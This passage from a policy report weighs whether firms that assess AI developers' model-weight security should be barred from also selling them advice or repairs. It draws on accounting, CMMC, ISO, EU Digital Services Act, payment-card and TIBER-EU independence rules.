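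The SEC is separately reviewing its independence rules. CFO Brew's *What you'll see from the SEC in 2026* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Hohl promised to insist on "rigorous independence and objectivity" and said his office would consider whether the rules needed updating for AI and a changing industry. By July 2026 he had a three-step plan. The SEC's staff will first update their published answers to common questions, then work with the PCAOB to align the two sets of rules, and then perhaps revisit the SEC's own rules, some of which may be out of date. Hohl said that no proposal to change the SEC's rules would come before 2027. The bans of 2002 and 2003 therefore remain in place for now. The officials in charge say they want to modernise them, but it is unclear how much they would loosen them.

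Private equity investment in accounting firms is one reason for the review. Investors often buy a stake in the tax and consulting business while licensed accountants keep the audit business. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, whose ethics code covers SOC 2 reports and the audits of private companies, began reviewing its own independence rules for such arrangements in 2025. The same problem could easily arise in AI security. If one investor owned both an assessor and a separate company that repaired developers' defences, a ban that covered only the assessor's own services would not apply to the repair company's work.

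## The case for banning assessors from advising or repairing for the same developer

The simplest way to apply the accountants' rule to AI would be to stop a firm from assessing any developer to which it also sells advice or remediation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) take this position directly from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They argue that the licensed outside bodies that several American states now want to check AI systems should, like auditors, be barred from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They spend only two sentences on the point, but most of the argument for it can be found in the rest of their paper and in other recent work.

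### Why supporters think disclosure is not enough

An insurer deciding whether to cover a developer against the theft of its model weights can't inspect how they are stored, and probably wouldn't know what to look for if it could. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of frontier developers, that many details of a developer's security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The insurer therefore has to trust the assessor's certificate.

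Company accounts are easier to check than a certificate of weight security. Readers can compare reported profits with the cash in the bank or with a rival's results, and short sellers make money by finding discrepancies. The certificate gives readers almost nothing to compare, and even a theft of the weights may never be discovered.

Meanwhile, the assessor has money at stake. The firm in the earlier example earns $1 million for the certificate and hopes for $10 million of design and repair work. Suppose a harsh report would raise its chance of losing the developer's business by 20 percentage points. A firm that sold only certificates would lose $200,000 in expected fees, but this firm would lose $2.2 million, more than twice what it earns from the assessment. The 20 points are invented, but this firm's expected loss would be eleven times as large for any figure.

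An assessor that hopes to sell repairs may instead exaggerate minor weaknesses to create work for itself. This weakens the claim that consulting always makes assessors lenient, but the case for a ban remains nearly as strong, because the insurer wants an accurate conclusion and a ban removes the incentive to exaggerate or understate weaknesses.

Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but such a rule addresses only the most direct form of the problem. Brundage and colleagues support the rule but consider it insufficient because an auditor may still believe that future work, or continued access to the developer, depends on favourable findings. Many AI assessors are also small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

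Apart from any financial motive, a firm that assesses its own work faces a self-review threat, which affects honest assessors too. Kalkar and colleagues draw on forensic science, where laboratories had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not protect examiners from bias. Unconscious bias can influence what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present the results. An assessor with three weeks on site has to leave most things untested. If the assessor's firm designed the storage for the model weights, its staff may sincerely believe that the storage is sound and spend the three weeks on something else.

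Disclosing the conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Suppose the certificate comes with a note that the assessor also earned $10 million from the developer for design work. The insurer now has a reason to trust the certificate less, but it can't tell how much less without repeating the test, and it has no second certificate to compare because the developer commissioned only one. Enron's shareholders were given similar information about Andersen's fees and made little use of it. Supporters of a ban would rather remove the conflict than ask readers to estimate its effect.

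Supporters of a ban can also argue that it would place little burden on developers and be easy to enforce. A developer could still buy design and repair work from any firm except its assessor, provided that enough good firms exist to fill both roles. Checking whether an assessor has a contract for such work is much easier than checking whether it has managed a conflict of interest well, which depends partly on what its staff were thinking.

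This argument is based on incentives, not on evidence that any security assessor has been lenient with a client. A ban also wouldn't remove the whole incentive, since the firm that sells only certificates still has $200,000 to lose.

### What the main proposals ask for

Brundage and colleagues come close to asking for a ban. They want audit firms to avoid relying on any one client for a material share of revenue, and to "maintain strict boundaries between assurance work and non-assurance work", with consulting as their example of non-assurance work. The proposal applies to weight security because the audits would cover the theft of models as well as misuse and misbehaviour. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, though not every author endorses every claim.

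Brundage and colleagues don't say whether their "strict boundary" would bar a firm from selling both services to the same developer or only require different departments to do the work. Elsewhere they recommend "restrictions on non-audit services", which could be partial. They also accept that AI auditing may need different safeguards because it has so few experts, as long as auditors justify and prominently disclose any departure from best practice. For example, people who have recently left a developer could work on an audit as specialist subcontractors instead of leading it. But the wording is broad enough for a firm to claim the same exception for a consulting contract, and in a field this small, many firms would probably try.

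The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluators that Transluce helped to launch, has its own standard, AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, payment may not depend on results, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Kalkar and colleagues also praise its guidance that anyone who directly owns equity in the company, or has an immediate family member who does, should stay off the evaluation.

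SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it follows the standard. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no money from others, and discloses which are which. It doesn't let developers exercise organisational or financial control over its work, or redact its reports to conceal unfavourable findings. These policies wouldn't stop an evaluator from selling a developer advice and disclosing the contract, unless the contract was large enough to give the developer financial control. The Forum's members may not have had consulting firms in mind. Several are nonprofits with little consulting to give up, unlike many companies that test corporate security.

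*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends writing safeguards for independence into the contract between evaluator and developer. One of these is rotation, which replaces evaluators before they become too familiar with a developer. The paper notes that different measures address different threats. Bringing in a new team from the same firm would reduce familiarity, but the firm would still have its consulting contract with the developer to protect.

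California considered a rule much closer to a ban and then dropped it. In September 2026 the state passed two laws about AI auditors, including AB 1405. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register. An earlier draft, which appears in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, barred an auditor with "a financial interest in the auditee other than financial compensation for performing an audit". Because it exempted only audit fees, the draft seems to have treated consulting fees as a forbidden interest, which would have settled the question the Illinois Act leaves open.

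The final law instead bars auditors from accepting an audit if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The legislature also replaced two 12-month bars on moving between an auditor and the company it audits with a ban on auditors seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. A large contract to design a developer's defences might well disqualify an auditor under the independence test. But the auditor will be the first to judge what is reasonable, and the state may not investigate until somebody complains.

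The other law, SB 813, requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for officially designated verification bodies. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the company being assessed may pay such a body at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The body must also manage its conflicts of interest and be independent of the company in its operations and management. The law doesn't mention consulting, so the agency could still decide to bar it. The European Union has not settled the matter either. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026 its AI Office was still asking experts what independence to require of outside evaluators of the most advanced models.

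### The accountants' list in security terms

Anyone drafting a ban could start from the services that Congress and the SEC barred in 2002 and 2003. Most have a counterpart in security, though some match more closely than others.

| Security service | Nearest service barred to auditors | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the storage for model weights | Designing financial information systems | Exact: the firm would later test its own design |
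| Rebuilding a faulty backup system | Installing financial information systems | Exact |
| Supplying an acting security chief | Standing in as finance director | Exact: the firm would make the decisions it then judges |
| Testifying for the developer as an expert witness after a theft | Legal and expert services | Exact |
| Running the developer's security monitoring | Taking over internal audit, or acting as management | Close: monitoring is continuous and includes responding to attacks |
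| Keeping the record of who has had access to the weights | Bookkeeping | Close: the assessor relies on the record but also tests much else |
| Selling the defensive product under test | Designing or installing financial information systems | Strained: the product is ready-made and the developer chooses it |
| Estimating the cost of a theft for an insurer | Valuations and actuarial services | Strained: the estimate is not one of the defences |

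The reason to forbid expert testimony is that an assessor hired to argue that a developer's defences were adequate becomes the developer's advocate, and is also defending its own certificate. A developer sued after a theft would naturally want to call the people who had tested its defences, and they could still tell the court what they tested and found, as an accountant can.

Products are harder to fit into the accountants' rules than consulting is, and they probably matter more. A company that sells monitoring software makes no decisions for the developer and may not have designed anything specially for it. Yet it has even more reason than a consultant to be lenient when it assesses a customer. Suppose 5,000 companies use the software and an assessment reveals that a skilled intruder can switch it off. Reporting the flaw would put sales to all 5,000 at risk, whereas a consultant who reports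 a flaw in a one-off design risks losing one client. Apollo's monitoring product, Watcher, would raise this problem if a developer used it and then hired Apollo to assess the quality of the developer's monitoring. The accountants' ban on designing systems does not clearly cover such a sale, so a ban for security assessors should name products separately.

Some of the accountants' categories, such as selling shares and promoting tax schemes, have no obvious equivalent in security. A rule copied from their 2002 list would also leave out joint research, which is common in AI. Irregular and Anthropic, for example, did a joint study on running models inside sealed hardware. If Anthropic adopted a design from the study, Irregular would have a reputation to protect when assessing it, even if Anthropic had never paid it for advice.

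### One developer or the whole industry

A client-specific ban stops a firm from assessing a developer that buys its advisory or remediation services, but lets it sell those services to other developers. Sector-wide separation stops an assessing firm from selling them to any developer. Kalkar and colleagues ask only for the client-specific ban, and would bar assessors from selling such services "to the companies they evaluate". Brundage and colleagues don't ask for sector-wide separation either.

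The client-specific ban works well against self-review, at least for work done within the look-back period, but less well against fee dependence, because a firm can assess a developer this year in the hope of advising it next year.

A ban limited to the same developer also allows two firms to trade favours, even without an agreement. Suppose that one firm designs OpenAI's weight storage and assesses Anthropic's, while a rival designs Anthropic's and assesses OpenAI's. Each firm's reports can then damage the other's reputation. If the first firm writes a harsh report on the rival's work at Anthropic, it can expect close scrutiny of its own work at OpenAI. Because there are so few frontier developers, the same firms would keep assessing each other's work, and they could easily develop a tacit understanding. This would rarely matter in an industry with thousands of clients.

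Sector-wide separation would prevent this, and it would also remove the hope of a later contract as long as the firm stayed in the assessment business. One objection is that it might leave assessors more dependent on each developer. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as too important once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, and that an auditor could stay below such a limit more easily if it also did other kinds of work. A firm that only assessed five developers, for $1 million each, would get 20% of its income from each. But the firm could still advise clients that aren't developers, and if it earned another $5 million from banks and hospitals, each developer's share would fall to 10%. The more serious objection is that one side or the other would lose skilled people, and the size of that loss depends on how many there are.

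### Bans that already exist outside finance

Four existing schemes outside accounting also separate assessors from consultants. They cover cybersecurity, management systems and online platforms, and some are much stricter than others.

| Scheme | What the assessor may not do | Look-back period | Affiliates | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC, for American defence contractors | Assess an organisation that it helped to prepare for a CMMC assessment | Three years | A sister company's consulting counts unless a legal firewall separates the two | Loss of credential or accreditation |
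| FedRAMP, for cloud services sold to American agencies | Assess a cloud service on which it advised | None fixed in the underlying standard, ISO/IEC 17020 | Depends on the firm's class of independence under that standard | Loss of FedRAMP recognition |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, for bodies that certify management systems | Sell management-system consultancy to anyone | Usually two years, if a related body did the consulting | The ban extends to companies that the certifier controls | Loss of accreditation |
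| Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, for the largest online platforms | Audit a platform to which it sold other services related to the matters audited | 12 months before the audit, and 12 months after it | Services to companies connected with the platform count too | Fines on the platform of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, is the closest of these to weight security. The Pentagon uses it to check that contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information, and at Level 2 private firms do much of the assessing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accreditation Body* section bars anyone from taking part in an organisation's Level 2 certification assessment if, within the previous three years, they worked as a consultant to prepare it for any CMMC assessment. The rule covers firms as well as individuals, and also requires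 them to avoid anything that could create even the appearance of a conflict of interest.

The ban applies only to work for the same client. People who hold CMMC's basic professional credential train partly to advise clients, and may also join assessment teams under supervision, according to another section of the Code of Federal Regulations. Consulting firms may likewise apply to become assessment firms, according to Security Magazine, but may not assess a company they have advised. Smithers' *Why a CMMC Assessor Cannot Offer Consultation Services to the Same Company* adds that the ban also covers consulting by an assessor's sister company, unless there is a "verifiable and legal" firewall between the two. Lawmakers worried about private equity owners with a stake in both an assessor and a repair company could adopt a similar rule, though a firewall would not stop the owner from profiting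 from both.

CMMC also has a way to catch people who break the rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' section *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* requires assessment firms to keep a list of their consulting clients, along with their assessment records, for six years, so an investigator can compare those clients with the organisations the firm assessed. The private body that accredits the firms must tell the Pentagon about a new investigation within 72 hours, and about its outcome within 15 business days of finishing. An earlier version of the conduct code allowed penalties up to the loss of a credential or accreditation, according to Infosec Institute's *CMMC-AB code of professional conduct*.

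The three-year bar covers only consulting "to prepare the organization for any CMMC assessment". A firm that had run a contractor's security monitoring for years, for reasons unrelated to certification, might fall outside the bar and face only the vaguer duty to avoid conflicts. A ban for AI developers should therefore cover work on a developer's defences, whatever its purpose.

The accrediting body itself also had a weakness early on. Its board members could not run assessment firms for two years, but they could sell CMMC consulting. A critic quoted in Nextgov's *DOD's Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* (2021) called this "pretty swampy", because a contractor in a dispute with its assessor could hire someone with power over that assessor's business. The current rule requires directors to disclose their conflicts to the Pentagon and stay out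 of CMMC work for a year after they leave. The Pentagon's CMMC office can also examine alleged conflicts at the accrediting body. A similar body for AI assessors would need to apply the ban to its directors from the start.

The Pentagon began putting CMMC into contracts only in November 2025, so it is too early to tell whether the three-year bar makes assessments more accurate. CMMC's design also makes it weaker support for a ban. Level 2 is not designed to stop state-level attackers. Level 3 adds defences for contractors that advanced hackers are more likely to target. At that level, where the Pentagon was most worried about foreign intelligence services, it uses its own assessors rather than private firms, however independent.

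FedRAMP, the American government's programme for approving cloud services, has used private assessors for more than a decade. These assessors may sell advice to cloud companies, but not to the ones they assess. Both FedRAMP and CMMC build on ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies. Its strictest class, Type A, bars an inspector from designing or supplying the kind of thing it inspects, and largely rules out common ownership with companies that do. Type C lets one firm design and inspect the same item, as long as different people do the two jobs. A law that only required AI assessors to comply with ISO/IEC 17020 would therefore not settle whether an assessor may also advise or repair for the same developer.

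The strictest of the four rules is in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which governs the bodies that issue certificates such as ISO 27001 for information security. A certification body, and any company it controls, may not offer management-system consultancy to anyone, even companies it will never certify. Consultancy means helping to set up or maintain the system, for example by writing its procedures. General training is allowed. If a related body outside the certifier's control did the consulting, the certifier usually has to wait two years before certifying the client. It must also wait two years if it carried out the client's internal audits.

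This is close to the sector-wide separation that the United States never imposed on accountants, and it hasn't prevented a large market from developing. Companies around the world hold tens of thousands of ISO 27001 certificates. Kalkar and colleagues point to a newer standard based on the same rules, ISO/IEC 42006, for bodies that certify how companies manage AI. But the comparison makes the ban look more workable than it would be for assessors of AI developers, because an ISO 27001 auditor mainly checks that a company has a sound process for managing its risks, and many more people can do that than can think like a foreign intelligence service.

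The ban covering the best-known companies is in Article 37 of the Digital Services Act. Very large platforms and search engines, such as Facebook and Google Search, must pay for an independent audit every year. In the 12 months before the audit, the auditor must not have sold the company any non-audit services related to the matters audited, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. This promise, which the American accounting rules don't require, is useful because it stops a firm from writing a favorable report and collecting a related consulting contract soon after. The same auditor may not do the job for more than ten years in a row.

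After the platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024, critics complained that auditors had relied heavily on benchmarks the platforms wrote for themselves, and that some auditors had declined to reach a conclusion on matters the European Commission was already investigating. Neither complaint was about consulting, and an auditor with no other business could have done the same, because the Act set few precise standards for auditors to apply. Assessments of weight security in Illinois could have similar problems, because the law there names no level of attacker that a developer's defences must stop.

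The ban also left some large commercial relationships intact. Ernst & Young audits the financial accounts of both Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and it carried out the first Digital Services Act audits of their platforms. This was legal because a financial audit isn't a non-audit service related to the platform's duties. But a firm in that position has much more to lose than the fee for one report. If an AI developer's financial auditor also assessed its weight security, a ban on advisory work and remediation wouldn't affect the larger fee the firm earns from the financial audit.

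None of the look-back periods in these schemes would suit model weights very well. A firm could design a developer's storage, wait three years and then certify it, even if the storage had not changed. A better rule would bar the firm for as long as the system it designed still protects the weights, and for at least a year or two in any case, because the fees it earned could also bias its assessment.

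A ban would also need a way to penalise assessors who break it. CMMC, FedRAMP and the ISO scheme all do this by withdrawing a firm's permission to assess, but nobody yet issues such permission for judging whether a developer could keep out a state-level attacker. California's register of AI auditors could fill that gap, since the state can remove auditors who break its rules, but it may not open until 2029. Until then, a state that wanted a ban would have to enforce it against the developer, by rejecting audits from firms that had worked on the same defences.

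## The case for allowing both under safeguards

Supporters of safeguards accept that a firm has a conflict of interest when it assesses defences it helped to design or repair. They would let the developer use the same firm for both jobs and manage the conflict with measures such as disclosure and separate teams. They worry that a ban would make the model weights less safe, even as it made the certificate more believable. Their case depends mostly on how state-level attackers behave and on how many outsiders a developer should give access to its defences.

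### What a ban could cost in security

Last year's sales don't change while an auditor checks them, but an intelligence service trying to steal a model's weights will look for another route when one is closed. Suppose the testers find an old backup account that can read an unencrypted copy of the weights. They probably also know which alarms stayed silent and which other accounts looked suspicious. If they help with the repair, they can attack each change the same afternoon and continue until they can no longer get in. If they were banned from helping, they would write a report, another firm would do the repair, and some of what they suspected but couldn't prove would be lost in the handover.

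Developers also change their systems frequently. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. A firm that works with the developer all year is more likely to notice such a change than one that visits once a year.

Familiarity also saves time. In a hypothetical twelve-week test, a newcomer might spend five weeks learning how the storage works and have seven left to attack it, while the firm that built it might need only one and have eleven left. A ban would not sacrifice all of that extra time, because a firm that only assesses can also get to know the system by returning every year. It can also retest a repair on the day another company finishes it, if the developer will pay for that. The argument is stronger for knowledge that people gain only by building the system, though the builders may also miss a flaw for the same reasons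 they let it in.

AI developers say they hire outsiders both to check their work and to help with it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives three reasons. An outsider can confirm the developer's own evaluation, for example by rerunning it; test the same conclusion by a different method, such as attacking the safeguards; or supplement the developer's staff, by designing tests in a specialised field or providing extra people during a busy period. The third role is closer to advisory work than to assessment, since its main purpose isn't to check the developer's claims.

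The Forum says that developers may combine these functions, and it wants assessors to make recommendations that developers can act on. It also thinks that reviews of a developer's whole safety argument work best when reviewers and developers exchange feedback repeatedly. But it was writing about tests of AI models, not the security of their weights, and it doesn't discuss whether one firm should both advise and assess. The Forum also represents the companies that pay the assessors, and those companies have an interest in keeping a wide choice of firms.

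A more distinctive argument for allowing both is that it limits how many firms hold sensitive details. An assessment of weight storage produces a list of weaknesses, some of them still open, and a spy who stole it could save months of work. Each extra firm gives the spy more people to bribe and another company's computers to break into. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need, and to show that they can protect it before they get it. Brundage and colleagues also mention the risk that information may pass between developers that share an auditor.

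This argument is weaker if the firm uses separate teams, the most popular safeguard. If eight people design the storage and another eight assess it, 16 people know the details whether or not they work for the same firm. Using one firm still has some benefit, because the developer doesn't have to rely on a second company's offices, computers and vetting, but it also puts the designs and the list of flaws in one place. Developers can reduce the risk from a second firm by making its staff work on site or on monitored devices, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. They also suggest showing different auditors different parts of the operation, but a state-level attacker might combine small flaws from several parts, and no single auditor would see the whole route.

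Supporters can also cite the shortage of experts, which is why Brundage and colleagues would relax the normal independence rules. For example, because many frontier AI experts own equity in a developer, members of the audit team could keep shares in the company under audit if they disclosed them, though the lead auditor should have no direct stake. A supporter could reasonably ask why a finished consulting contract should disqualify a whole firm when shares don't disqualify a team member. However, Brundage and colleagues also say that information security already has a more established supply of testers than other parts of AI auditing. Relaxing the rules is therefore harder to justify for the security of model weights, unless few of those testers could imitate an attack by an intelligence service.

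### Advice without control in SOC 2 reports

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) lets accountants sell some security advice to companies whose SOC 2 reports they write. If its code doesn't settle a case directly, accountants must identify the threats to their independence, judge how serious those threats are, and apply safeguards to reduce them to an acceptable level. If no safeguard is good enough, they should decline or stop the work, as the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains. They must also keep a record of the safeguards they apply.

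Under the AICPA's *Code of Professional Conduct* (2026), some services make an accountant not independent, whatever safeguards are in place. These include designing or developing a system that the accountant will examine, taking continuing responsibility for the security of a client's network, and providing its electronic backups. But accountants may analyse the network and recommend changes, assess the client's security policies, or install certain updates that other people wrote, as long as each job is separate and has an end. They may also configure another company's off-the-shelf software with settings that the client has chosen, but they may not rewrite its code.

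According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Maintaining independence with nonattest services*, the client's managers must also keep all management responsibilities, name somebody with suitable skills, knowledge or experience to oversee the work, evaluate the results, and accept responsibility for them. This might be difficult for an AI developer that is hiring the firm because nobody on its staff has defended a network against an intelligence service. If the person overseeing the work approves whatever the firm proposes, the firm is in effect making the client's decisions.

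The AICPA's rules are not much looser than the SEC's, which make a similar distinction between recommending controls and designing them. They are therefore a good precedent for letting assessors give advice, but not for letting them do major repairs.

The AICPA's independence rules may also matter in Illinois, where the law doesn't clearly forbid an auditor from consulting. Mullins reports in *PEEC releases clarifying guidance on independence in SSAE engagements* that accountants wrote most of the AICPA's independence guidance with financial statements in mind, but that it also covers other attestation work. The AICPA has revised the wording to make this clearer, effective June 2026. An accounting firm that audited a developer's safety framework under the AICPA's attestation standards therefore could not design the developer's storage for its model weights at the same time, even if the Illinois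 Act allowed it. A security company outside the accounting profession would not have to follow the AICPA's code.

A method that depends on accountants' judgement works only if they are free to exercise that judgement. The Journal of Accountancy warns about companies that sell software to help clients prepare for SOC 2 examinations. Some arrangements bundle the software with the examination and let the software company set the auditor's fee. Others impose deadlines or forbid the auditor to disparage the software company. This pressure comes from a company other than the assessor or the client, so a ban on advisory work or a rule on separate teams would not deal with it.

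### Selling the product and assessing the customer

The payment card industry is much more permissive. Companies that handle card numbers must meet its security standard, and many hire an approved firm to assess them. The assessor's report goes to the card companies or the banks that process the payments.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements for Qualified Security Assessors* (2021) allow a firm to sell firewalls, encryption and other defences to the customers it assesses. If a customer uses any security product that the firm made, owns, configured or manages, the firm must disclose this in its report. When it recommends its own product as a remedy, it must also recommend alternatives on the market. It may not claim that the standard requires its products, or use its approved status to sell services that the customer doesn't need for compliance. Its assessors must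 declare potential conflicts in writing when they join and every year afterwards. The only companies a firm may not assess are those with which it shares ownership or control, or in which it has invested.

The rule is stricter for individuals than for firms. Anyone who designs, supplies, installs or even recommends a control may not assess it, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Is a QSA Employee that designs, develops, or implements specific controls*. A colleague at the same firm may assess it if the firm can document and defend the separation between the two. A firm that meets this condition can rebuild a customer's whole system and still assess it.

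This arrangement is easier to justify for assessments of card security than of model-weight security. The card standard sets out detailed requirements, so an outsider can often tell whether an assessor ignored a missing control. Thieves also tend to use the card numbers they steal, which lets banks trace the fraud to the shop that lost them. Assessors of weight security must make far more judgements, and may never learn that a judgement was wrong.

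### How European regulators vet the testers

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a framework, TIBER-EU, for tests that are closer to what an AI developer would need. Hired testers attack the live systems of a bank or other financial company, and the ECB wants them to be able to "mimic a nation state actor". One team studies who might attack the bank and how. A second, the red team, then attacks for at least 12 weeks without the bank's defenders, the blue team, knowing. A small group inside the bank hires the firms and runs the test, and an official called the test manager oversees it.

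The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) bars a firm from taking part if its current or past services for the bank create a conflict of interest, which means a risk that those services will unduly influence its professional judgement. The guidance has no list of barred services like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley. The bank may hire a former supplier if both can show that the conflict has ended. The test manager can demand documents and object, and the bank must not sign the contract if the test manager finds that the firm doesn't meet the requirements. The red team's employer may not do the blue team's work during the test. If one firm provides both the research and the attackers, it must keep the two teams separate.

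The ECB also "highly" recommends using new firms for every test, because they bring a fresh outlook and different methods. This counts against the argument from familiarity. Even for tests that imitate state attackers, the ECB apparently thinks a new firm's ideas are worth the time the firm needs to learn the system.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) makes similar tests compulsory for many large financial companies. According to the European Supervisory Authorities, respondents to a consultation on a draft mostly thought the requirements for testers were too strict for such a small market. The final regulation lets a company use a firm that misses some requirements in exceptional circumstances, if the company reduces the resulting risks and records how. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar exception, but under the regulation the company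 has to persuade an official before the test, which is a much better check than a disclosure that readers see afterwards.

Testers help the defenders after the attack is over. The red and blue teams replay it together and then try other attacks, sometimes on the live systems. The bank gets much of what the testers learned without paying them to design or rebuild anything. Supporters of a ban could also accept this kind of help, which weakens the claim that a ban would force testers to give a grade and no further help.

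If a developer hired one firm to work on its weight storage and to assess it, the three sets of rules would give quite different answers:

| Work for the same developer | SOC 2 | Payment cards | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend that two people approve every export of the weights | Yes, as a separate job | Yes, if a colleague assesses the rule | Only if it creates no conflict |
| Write the software that enforces this rule | No | Yes, if a colleague assesses it | Only if any conflict has ended |
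| Run the security monitoring | No | Yes, with disclosure and a different assessor | Not during the test |
| Sell its own monitoring software | No, if the software does work that the firm may not do itself | Yes, with disclosure in the report | Only if it creates no conflict |

### What each safeguard stops and what it misses

Disclosure to a regulator is more useful than disclosure to the public. Unlike an insurer, a regulator with the right powers could read the contracts and the full findings, and order a second test. It could also compare firms, and might notice that one of them writes milder reports about developers that buy its repairs. Disclosure works best before the assessment starts. But it does not change the firm's motives, and it achieves little if nobody at the regulator understands the findings.

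Separate teams prevent the most direct form of self-review, in which people judge their own designs. They do less to remove shared assumptions. If a firm has told clients for years that a certain kind of sealed hardware is safe, its assessors may believe it as firmly as its designers do. Assessors may also hesitate to embarrass colleagues, especially in a firm of 20 people where everyone knows who designed what. A firm that small may not have enough experts for two good teams.

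A second reviewer, who did none of the original work, checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This can catch a serious finding that was in the testers' notes but left out of the final report. Accounting firms already have outside accountants review their work, and the AICPA has given those reviewers guidance on SOC 2 as firms do more of it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. But a reviewer can't learn from the notes about an attack route that nobody tried. A better reviewer would spend a few days on site repeating some of the tests and trying new ones. If the reviewer comes from outside the firm, the developer has to share its secrets with another company, which supporters of safeguards hoped to avoid.

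Board approval takes the decision away from the managers whose work is being assessed. Without it, a security chief could reward a lenient report with a repair contract and tell nobody. Directors can ask why the developer needs this firm, and refuse if the answer is poor. But they may not understand the answer, and they too would like a good certificate, particularly if the company is about to raise money. Board approval is therefore better at stopping private deals between managers and assessors than at protecting outsiders who rely on the certificate.

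Signed findings make specific people answerable for the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues cite research showing that financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign. They add that a signature may discourage a lead auditor from acting as a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. But a signature works partly because the signer fears being proved wrong, and that fear is weaker when a theft may never be discovered. Signing also does not prevent honest mistakes. Publishing the names would tell foreign intelligence services whom to target, so it would be safer for assessors to sign a copy that goes only to the board and the regulator.

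### The objection that both teams share the profits

Critics reply that two teams in one firm still depend on the same income. Accounting firms disagree about this. One of them, Sensiba, argues in *AICPA Emphasizes Auditor Independence in the SOC 2 Industry* that a company's independence is threatened if it audits a client's controls and also provides services central to them. Sensiba has an interest in this view because it competes for SOC 2 work with firms that sell such services, but the concern is reasonable. An assessor at the same firm as the designers may know that a harsh report could cost the firm a $10 million contract, and the person who decides on the assessor's promotion will know it too.

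The temptation is much stronger in small firms. Suppose the contract would bring in $2 million of profit. Shared equally among 200 partners, that is $10,000 each, which few would risk their careers for, but in a firm with four owners it is $500,000 each. Separate teams are therefore a more convincing safeguard in large consulting firms than in the small specialist firms that do much of the work on frontier AI.

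Supporters of safeguards can answer that the firm should separate the finances of the two businesses as well as their staff. Assessors' pay could depend only on the assessment business, as the British regulator wants for audit partners, so that they gain nothing from design or repair work. A ban wouldn't end assessors' dependence on developers' fees either. A large firm could also lose other clients if they learn that it approved bad defences, although this matters less when the developer may never discover a theft.

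Separate pay is a good but incomplete answer to the complaint about profits, because the firm's leaders still benefit from both businesses and choose who runs the assessments. Someone outside the firm would need the power to refuse the arrangement, as the test manager has under TIBER-EU. The Illinois Act's audit provisions give nobody that power. A state that did so, and also adopted the AICPA's limits on designing and running a client's systems, would come fairly close to a client-specific ban, because the developer could buy little more than one-off advice and small repairs from its assessor.

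## The case for changing who chooses and pays the assessor

Under either a ban on extra services or a set of safeguards, the developer could still choose its assessor, pay it and replace it the following year. Supporters of a third position think this is the larger conflict of interest, and that Sarbanes-Oxley failed to address it by letting companies keep hiring their own auditors. An assessor that sells only assessments may want to be rehired even more than a consulting firm does, because it has no other kind of work.

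Refusing fees doesn't solve the problem, because assessors also need access to a developer's future models. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, cannot stop the hope of that access from influencing a current evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the developer. This condition is close to a client-specific ban, but the developer would still choose the evaluator and decide whether to invite it back.

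### How much one client can matter

Suppose a security firm gets $3 million of its $20 million annual revenue, or 15%, from one developer. Other fields commonly set the limit for a single client at 10% or 15%. The firm is over the lower limit, and it breaks the higher one only if the rule covers clients at exactly 15%. If the firm then lost an unrelated client worth $1 million, the developer's share would rise to 15.8%, even though nothing about their relationship had changed.

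To meet the 10% limit, the firm could find another $10 million of work elsewhere. It could instead do less for the developer, reducing the fee to just under $1.9 million. A $2 million fee would still exceed the limit because the firm's total revenue would fall too.

The effect of a ban on advisory work and remediation depends on what the $3 million pays for. If $1 million is for assessment and $2 million is for remediation, a ban would cut the developer's share to 5.6%. If all of it is for assessment, a ban would not change that share.

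The share of an assessor's revenue that comes from one client can be a poor measure of the temptation to please that client. Suppose a developer pays $3 million a year. If a small firm makes $2 million in annual profit and keeps all its staff after the developer leaves, it will lose $1 million that year. At a firm with revenue of $2 billion, the same client provides only 0.15%, but the career of the partner in charge of the account may depend on it. Fee limits based on revenue share therefore mostly restrict small specialists, and could push work towards large firms that have more other services to sell.

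### Verifiers that developers choose

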